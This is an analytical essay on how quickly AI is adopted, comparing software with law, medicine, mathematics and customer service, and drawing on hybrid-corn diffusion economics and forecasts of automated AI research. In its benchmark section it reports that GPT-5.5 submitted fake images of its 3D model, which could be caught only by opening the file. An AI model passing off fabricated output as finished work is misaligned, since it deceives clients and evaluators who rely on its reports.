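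Programmers have done much the same. Many appear to use personal accounts, and some have bypassed their company's approved tools. Organisations' caution slows a technology much less when employees can get it without asking.

The second, more ambitious part of the reply is that it would hardly matter if a food wholesaler took 20 years to adopt AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If those models speed up AI research enough, the resulting AI could help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

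In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer Alexander's response point by point because they feel it mostly "talks past us". They don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, where better technical design can't remove them. They also argue that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions, so widespread use of AI in those professions doesn't show that people are using it recklessly.

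This caution seems justified, given the figures for doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Clinical decisions include more than diagnosis, but the gap is still hard to explain. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument never applied to most programming. For ordinary work, Alexander's point that people bring in AI themselves fits the facts well.

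Aggressive adopters may also determine how fast everyone else adopts AI, most clearly if they take customers from cautious rivals. Counts of users, commits or releases can't show whether that has happened.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse for missing capability?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a different objection. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting that the models can't yet do most jobs. He makes an exception for coding, where he accepts that AI already provides a lot of value.

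Patel borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled immigrants with experience and initiative start contributing to a new economy straight away, and nobody says they need decades to diffuse. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pass what it learned to every other copy. The employer would also avoid the risk of a bad hire by copying a model that had already worked well. Companies hire people constantly despite the trouble and expense, so Patel concludes that they would adopt such an AI very quickly.

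In Patel's view, the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, every job includes hundreds of such small tasks, and nobody will build a separate training process for each.

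The software case supports part of this. Once agents could carry out whole tasks, daily use rose fast, even in banks and other firms that usually buy technology slowly. Patel later suggested that coding agents can manage without learning on the job because a program's files already record much of what a new employee would have to learn. If he is right, AI spread first in software because the models could do more of the work there, and programmers may be no more adaptable than anyone else.

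But people can also be slow to use a tool that already works. Few ChatGPT users chose "thinking" models in the first year, and many engineers at SoftHouse didn't adopt the firm's AI tools. Capability seems necessary for fast adoption but not sufficient.

Patel's use of revenue as evidence is also close to circular. He reasons that if AI could do knowledge workers' jobs, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, and since they don't, it can't. But someone who believes in slow diffusion would expect low revenue even from a fully capable model. He puts the shortfall at four orders of magnitude, or ten thousand times, which seems too high. Anthropic alone was taking in about $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, and even the $50 trillion he later gave for all human wages is only 5,000 times that.

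*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests a better test, which is to consider what would happen if AI companies stopped releasing new models today. If missing capability were the only obstacle, people would soon run out of new uses for the existing models. The commentary predicts that they would instead keep finding uses for years, and that after ten years AI would do most of today's white-collar digital tasks. Nobody has run this experiment, but one can ask whether programmers get more out of a given model the longer they use it.

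The evidence on the cause is mixed, since the results from He and colleagues suggest practice and those from Demirer and colleagues suggest better models. Both probably contributed, but even practice seems to have produced gains within months, not decades.

### "Extremely fast, but not instant"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described one exponential curve for the capability of the models and a second, which follows behind it, for their spread through the economy. He expects this spread to be much faster than that of any earlier technology but still limited.

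Amodei's main example is Claude Code. A developer at a large company could install it as easily as one at a start-up, yet individuals and start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. A large company has to get the tool past its lawyers and its security and compliance staff. Someone has to persuade its leaders that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, and the leaders then have to explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei added that large companies are still adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and that some have shortened their normal purchasing process.

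This answers Patel fairly directly, since the product is the same and only the customer differs. Patel accepted that such steps would slow adoption slightly. He and Amodei still disagree about how much of the present shortfall those steps explain, though Amodei agreed that current models were not yet equal to people in general.

He also separated milestones that people often confuse. AI can write 90% of the code while doing far less than 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include setting up systems and testing features. Even when it does all of today's tasks, engineers may have new ones. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but later still. At the time, he estimated that coding models sped up overall work by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

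Amodei sells AI tools and can watch his customers adopt them, but he still overestimated how fast adoption would be. In 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. The LessWrong commentary calls the prediction clearly wrong for the world as a whole, and attributes the error mostly to his overestimating diffusion.

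Amodei has an interest in persuading people that his product will spread quickly, but Anthropic also has to decide years in advance how many data centres to pay for. He said that even if extremely capable models arrived within a year or two, trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one or two years, or perhaps five. If he bought computing power for growth that came a year late, the company could go bankrupt. This risk is better evidence that he believes in the lag than anything he might say to promote Claude.

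### What hybrid corn shows about uneven adoption

Fast adoption in one field and slow adoption overall can easily coexist. The classic demonstration comes from farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed much earlier and faster than others. He fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each state or district:

Share of corn acreage = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt)), where t is time in years.

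K is the ceiling, the share that farmers eventually plant with hybrids. The slope, b, measures how fast they get there, and a sets the starting date, which he called the origin. An area with a slope of 1 goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in about four years, and an area with a slope of 0.5 takes about eight.

The start date, speed and final level of adoption all varied a great deal. Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that hybrids made up 10% of the corn in parts of Iowa by 1936, but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948. Iowa's farmers also went from 10% to 90% faster than Alabama's. By 1959, hybrids covered nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt, but the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had levelled off at 30–60%.

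For the first decade, most southern farmers had no hybrids worth adopting, so their delay doesn't show that they were set in their ways. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

Even after good seed arrived, southern farmers adopted it more slowly because they had less to gain. Hybrids raised yields by about 15–20% almost everywhere, but a 15% gain is 7.5 bushels an acre on land that produces 50 and three on land that produces 20. Griliches found that differences in profit explained much of the variation in how fast hybrids spread and what share of corn acreage they eventually reached.

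Griliches's corn study suggests that Patel's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about words. When a field lacks a tool that suits its work, adoption starts late. Patel calls this a lack of capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor would often call it slow innovation, the second of their four stages. They disagree more about what happens once a good tool exists. Griliches found that the seed's availability and farmers' willingness to plant it both mattered, and AI adoption probably also depends on both the availability of suitable tools and people's willingness to use them.

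Hybrid corn is an imperfect comparison because a farmer could switch seed one field at a time without reorganising the farm. That makes it a better model of adoption than of the changes that may have to follow. Hybrid seed also improved much more slowly than coding agents. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depends simply on time, and that he had explored making it depend directly on profitability. A curve based on profitability would be more realistic for a technology that improves every few months.

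### Fast fields and a slow average

Suppose an economy has five equally large fields, each of which takes four years to go from 12% to 88% use of AI. If a new field starts every six years, the economy as a whole takes about 23 years to cover the same range. Adoption would therefore look rapid within any single field but slow in the economy-wide average.

A second invented example shows how little one fast field adds to the average. If AI does 90% of the work in a field that makes up 5% of all work, and 10% of the work everywhere else, its overall share is:

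(0.05 × 90%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%.

Raising the fast field from 90% to 100% would bring the average only to 14.5%, while raising all the others from 10% to 20% would bring it to 23.5%. The real figures are less extreme. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 4% of US employment, and AI assisted about 15% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026. If people in those jobs work average hours, they add about 0.6 percentage points to the national share of work hours assisted by AI.

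However, software can matter more than its size suggests, because every other field uses it and AI companies use it to build better AI. If faster coding led to much better models, software's small weight in average adoption would understate its importance. This is the main reason the AI Futures Project cares less about average adoption than economists do.

### Who says diffusion is uniformly slow?

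It is hard to find anyone who claims that AI must spread slowly in every field, a claim that its fast spread in software would refute. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute allowed for different speeds in different sectors. But some of its language was more sweeping, including a sentence that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes: "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years." Critics understandably took this as a claim about every field.

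Lee Vinsel comes closer to a general claim, telling historians in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). But normal adoption can differ greatly between fields, as it did with corn.

On the other side, Patel exempts coding from his complaint that AI lacks capability, and the AI Futures Project expects many laggards but thinks they won't matter much. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that code is an early indicator of what will happen everywhere else, and that other fields are on the same exponential curve but moving more slowly.

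Everyone in the current dispute accepts that fields differ. The fast adoption of AI in software engineering makes the slow-diffusion view less plausible for other ordinary office work, because habits and learning curves were weak obstacles in at least one large profession. It is much weaker evidence against slow diffusion in high-stakes work, where the case for slow diffusion never depended on habits alone.

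### Could anything count against the slow-diffusion view?

If diffusion speed can vary by field, so that slow fields support the slow-diffusion view and fast ones are treated as exceptions, the view may predict nothing. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection to the word "normal". Narayanan expects AI to automate broad and growing parts of human occupations, and the post argues that a change of that size would be highly abnormal.

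Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own statements invite the objection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their thesis is "almost tautological" to many readers and describe it as a very weak claim. Its core is that AI affects society through a long chain of causes, which gives people many chances to shape the result. They also don't count new breakthroughs as evidence against the thesis. The June essay's account of deciding is similarly hard to test. If human judgment moves to a higher-level decision whenever AI takes one over, whatever people still do will count as deciding.

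Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is that people can draw testable predictions from a framework that is itself hard to refute. Diffusion of innovations is such a framework, and Griliches still drew testable conclusions about where corn would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made some risky predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, a claim that *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes as either already false or about to be.

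The guide says the thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself, but a footnote concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) went further and called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, occurs. This makes the claim clearer but sets aside the case that Alexander cares about most.

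Proponents of the slow-diffusion view would have to say in advance which fields will adopt AI slowly, and roughly how much slower they will be, to make the view testable for ordinary work. If they cite software's light regulation only after programmers have adopted AI, they are explaining the adoption rather than predicting it. Patel needs a measure of capability that doesn't depend on revenue, and Amodei needs to say how slow adoption could be before he would stop calling it fast.

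Some future observations in software would still be informative:

| Observation in software | Whom it would count against | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| At ordinary firms, finished software grows nearly as fast as code, with no extra human review | Narayanan and Kapoor | Chen and Stratton's latest estimates are 44% more code and 14% more completed issues |
| Firms routinely ship critical code that no person has checked, and it causes little harm | Narayanan and Kapoor | No good figures |
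| Developers keep getting much more out of the same model for years | Patel | Mixed, and measured only over months |
| Large firms stay years behind start-ups with the same tool | Amodei | He puts the delay at many months |
| Firms that rely on AI most gain no ground on cautious rivals | AI Futures Project | No direct test |

The first row is the most important, but it is too early to conclude much from it because agents became common only in 2025. One would expect a 14% gain in completed work by mid-2026 whether reorganisation takes decades or two to three years. Likewise, factories that had owned electric motors for 18 months would have looked much the same whether the full benefits were five years away or forty.

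By about 2030, the evidence should favour one of the two predictions. If ordinary firms are by then finishing several times as much software with the same number of people, it will be hard to argue that reorganisation takes decades even in lightly regulated fields. If their output is still up by only 20% or 30% despite much better models, Amodei and Alexander will have to explain why the field that adopted AI first gained so little from it.

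## Will other fields follow software?

If Amodei is right that code is an early indicator for other work, accountants and lawyers will hand whole tasks to agents within a few years. Haldar disagrees. He thinks programming suits AI unusually well and people are wrong to copy its methods elsewhere. He distinguishes an agent, which plans its own steps and changes the plan when something fails, from a workflow, a fixed sequence in which a model helps with some of the steps. Coding agents can improvise because programmers have written down so much about how they do their work. He thinks most other fields need better workflows rather than agents.

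Feedback also arrives later in those fields. A marketing team may wait months to see whether customers respond, and a client may not learn whether legal advice was good until the case ends years later. Haldar offers these points as opinion, without data. If he is right, fields without software's advantages should stay at the chatting and drafting stage even as models improve, whereas if Amodei is right, each field should start delegating work to AI soon after good tools for it appear.

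### Five fields compared

The entries below on checking, regulation and skill are rough judgements. The figures for AI use measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Field | Can a machine check the output? | Regulation | Users' technical skill | Observed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Largely, once someone has written tests | Light for most programs | High | 78% of computing workers use AI; nearly half of agents' tool calls at Anthropic |
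| Mathematics | Yes, once the proof is in a formal language | Almost none | High | AI helped resolve many famous open problems in 2026 |
| Customer service | Partly | Mostly light | Mixed | At most a few percent of agents' tool calls at Anthropic |
| Law | Rarely | Strict about who may represent clients | Mixed | 53% of legal workers use AI, from a small sample |
| Medicine | Rarely, and often only after months | Strict | Mixed | 72% of doctors have some use for AI; 17% use it to assist with diagnosis |

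A field doesn't seem to need any of software's advantages to make some use of AI. Most doctors use it for something, although they work under strict rules and machines can check little of their work. Delegating whole tasks to AI may depend on at least one of those advantages. The clearest examples of delegation are in software and mathematics, where machines can check most of the output. But both fields are also lightly regulated and full of technically skilled people, so comparing them with law and medicine can't show which advantage matters.

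### Mathematics has the same advantages

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. This is a stronger check than software usually gets, because a Lean proof covers every case in the theorem, while a test of the postcode fix covers only the postcodes someone thought to try. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem as written in Lean is the one people care about.

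Mathematics changed quickly once models were good enough. In 2026, AI helped resolve many famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, often with proofs checked by computer in Lean. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal language in 30 hours.

Such results don't show how many mathematicians use AI, since a few people at AI companies could produce many of them. Even after a computer has confirmed that a proof is correct, people still have to understand it and decide whether it matters. If AI keeps producing proofs this fast, that work could become the bottleneck, much as code review did in software.

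Mathematics counts against some of the smaller explanations for software's lead. Mathematics departments are a tiny market compared with software companies, and people probably don't attempt famous open problems to rank higher on an employer's token leaderboard. But mathematics doesn't help separate the effect of checkable output from the effects of light regulation and technical skill, because it has all three.

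### Customer service could separate the explanations

In most shops, customer service is lightly regulated and the staff aren't programmers. Only some of the work is easy to check. A computer can confirm that a refund reached the right account, but not that a customer whose parcel went missing was happy with the answer. The number of closed chats is a poor measure of satisfaction, because some chats close when the customer gives up.

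Customer service is also lightly regulated, so if light regulation were enough to make agents spread, they should be spreading there as they did in software. Anthropic's count of tool calls suggests they have spread much further in software. But the count probably exaggerates software's lead, and many companies buy customer-service agents from other suppliers, so the count is too weak as evidence to settle whether light regulation is enough.

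A better test would compare different tasks under the same rules. Suppose a retailer lets AI agents handle refunds and complaints, with the same staff supervising both. If the agents completed 80% of the refunds after a year but only 20% of the complaints, neither regulation nor the staff's technical skill could explain the difference. The reason could be that refunds are easier to check, although complaints may also be harder to resolve.

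*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had spread from engineering to the company's other departments. Sales staff closed more sales per person, and the company processed more contracts. The output of individual employees, followed over time, also rose as they adopted new AI tools. A test suite can't check a contract negotiation, so agents can apparently be useful without that kind of check.

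But Anthropic is a very favourable place for this. By August, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and colleagues could presumably help anyone who got stuck. Sales per person might have risen even without AI, because demand for Claude was growing. The study is better evidence that agents can do such work than that an ordinary sales department will soon use them.

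### What agents can do beyond code

The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, introduced it in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in 23 kinds of work including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours.

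For each project, an agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% in July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of these projects have no equivalent of a compiler or a test suite, so the gains are evidence against the view that AI will improve quickly only where machines can check the output.

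Part of the improvement came from how the testers set up the agents. In July, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the finished files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back if it found faults. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The testers completed only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the testing, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

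An agent that judges work critically can partly substitute for tests, but it will struggle to improve its own work if it can't reliably tell good from bad. When the testers tried replacing the human judges with AI, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

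Other tests give mixed results. The best model scored 75.5% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which include investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take professionals hours. But when Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Perhaps this is because employees rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, while freelance projects come with written instructions. That would fit Patel's argument about learning on the job.

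None of these scores measures adoption. A client might not know that an agent could do the project, or might prefer to deal with a person. The freelance market does show signs of change. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the marketplace Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI. Upwork lost only 4.1% of its active clients. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. Clients may also leave a marketplace to cut costs or hire elsewhere, so these figures don't show how many replaced a freelancer with an agent.

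### Other fields can borrow software's advantages

Agents don't need a special product for each profession if they can do the work by writing programs. A warehouse manager who wants to know which suppliers deliver late could ask an agent to compare two years of orders with the delivery records. The agent writes a short program, runs it and fixes any errors, and she may never look at the code. She can check the result by looking up a few deliveries she remembers. Anthropic found that people in other occupations do nearly as well as programmers in Claude Code, which suggests that such requests often work.

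Malo and colleagues ask whether organisations will go further and build software they would otherwise have bought. The cost of buying includes the subscription, connecting and administering the product, and being tied to one supplier. The cost of building includes writing and checking the program, moving the data across, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. An organisation should build when building costs less, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience.

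Suppose a department would pay $12,000 over three years for a screen recorder, including administration. With invented figures, building one might cost:

| Cost over three years | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Checking it | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Moving existing recordings | $500 | $500 |
| Hosting and maintenance | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Expected cost of failures | $1,000 | $1,000 |
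| Total | $40,700 | $11,700 |

In this case, agents make building slightly cheaper than buying. But even if writing the program were free, the total cost of building would fall only to $10,700. Further savings would have to come mostly from making maintenance and checking cheaper, a problem programmers also face.

People are creating more software. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages (reusable pieces of code) on PyPI, the main collection for Python, grew by 23% a year after February 2025, compared with 1% a year in the two years before. The share of new GitHub projects that describe themselves as an "open source alternative" more than tripled between 2022 and the latest 12 months, to 11.9 per 100,000. For 12 commercial products, including Photoshop and Notion, a broad search found 575 possible open-source replacements, a third of them less than two years old. The true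 number of replacements is probably lower, because the search relied partly on keywords.

Their most dramatic example is the Craft suite, a set of 12 programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. Its developers and their agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. But the typical program was only 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own plans, and none had got beyond an early test version.

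Evidence that customers have stopped buying software is weaker. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. But that could mean a single purchase, and the survey didn't measure how much money was involved or whether the replacement worked. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 18.6% of the people who built software in-house said they were replacing a paid supplier. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team.

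National statistics show no shift toward in-house software so far. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of US software investment that went to packaged products rose from 46.3% to 49.6%, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. A shift could easily be missing from these figures, because statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers built twice as much for the same pay, the measured investment would not change. The data also end in 2025, before most of the growth in agents.

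Malo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't link any particular customer's home-made program to a cancelled subscription. The Stack Overflow and McKinsey surveys also don't show how often people in other fields, such as lawyers or nurses, build their own tools. Stack Overflow surveys mostly developers, and the organisations in McKinsey's survey may have relied on their own programmers.

Narayanan and Kapoor bet that this kind of democratisation will be limited. Some people predict, for example, that lawyers will build legal software because knowing the law will matter more than knowing how to program. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and were disappointed each time. In their view, the hard part was having the skilled judgement to make good decisions and remain accountable for the result, not learning the syntax.

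The precedent is weaker than it looks, because those languages still required exact instructions, while an agent accepts a description in plain English. Anthropic's study of Claude Code also suggests that much of the necessary judgement is knowledge of the task, which the lawyer has and the programmer may lack. But the judgement needed for a program that others depend on is harder to acquire, because someone has to plan for the program's mistakes. A mistake in a payroll program gives hundreds of people the wrong wages, whereas one in the warehouse manager's program leads her to phone the wrong supplier.

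Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the disagreement may be partly about words, since people who build software in future will need some mixture of software, AI and professional skills. Without an agreed measure, both sides could claim to have won the bet. The result might also differ between small personal tools and large shared systems, and the small tools are the ones that could spread AI through other fields without much reorganisation.

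### Can faster coding speed up AI research?

Software could also affect other fields by helping AI companies build better models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that the figure was 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

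AI's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the research is going. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of coding tools, tried to estimate the speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

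The AI Futures Project turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even if the 26% of work that Claude led took no time, and everything else went at its old speed, the whole would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, people would also have to do the other 74% about a quarter faster. That is plausible if Claude helps with nearly all of it, but progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because staff work faster.

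The estimate surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

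They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only scenarios that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

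These methods depend heavily on data from a single company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The METR report was the biggest influence on the forecast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters have also revised their views in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was only about 65% as fast as in their original scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

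A deliberate slowdown is also possible. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace, because they don't think companies are on track to make such an AI safe. According to Anthropic's post, Amodei has called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development.

### Bottlenecks outside the lab

Even at Anthropic, people have become the bottleneck as agents produce more. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week, so staff have built tools to monitor the agents instead. If this works safely at AI companies, other firms may be able to copy the methods, but they will have to adapt them to their own rules and records.

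Narayanan and Kapoor would reply to forecasts like these that accountability and regulation still protect most professions from rapid change. A model that outperformed every expert in 2028 would remove lack of capability as an obstacle in every field. It wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, or change who may represent a client in court or who is liable when a treatment goes wrong.

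This reply is much stronger for law and medicine than for ordinary office work. A marketing team doesn't need a licence or a clinical trial to use an agent that can do its work. The team would still need to get approval, learn to trust the agent and reorganise around it, but programmers got approval and developed some trust within about three years.
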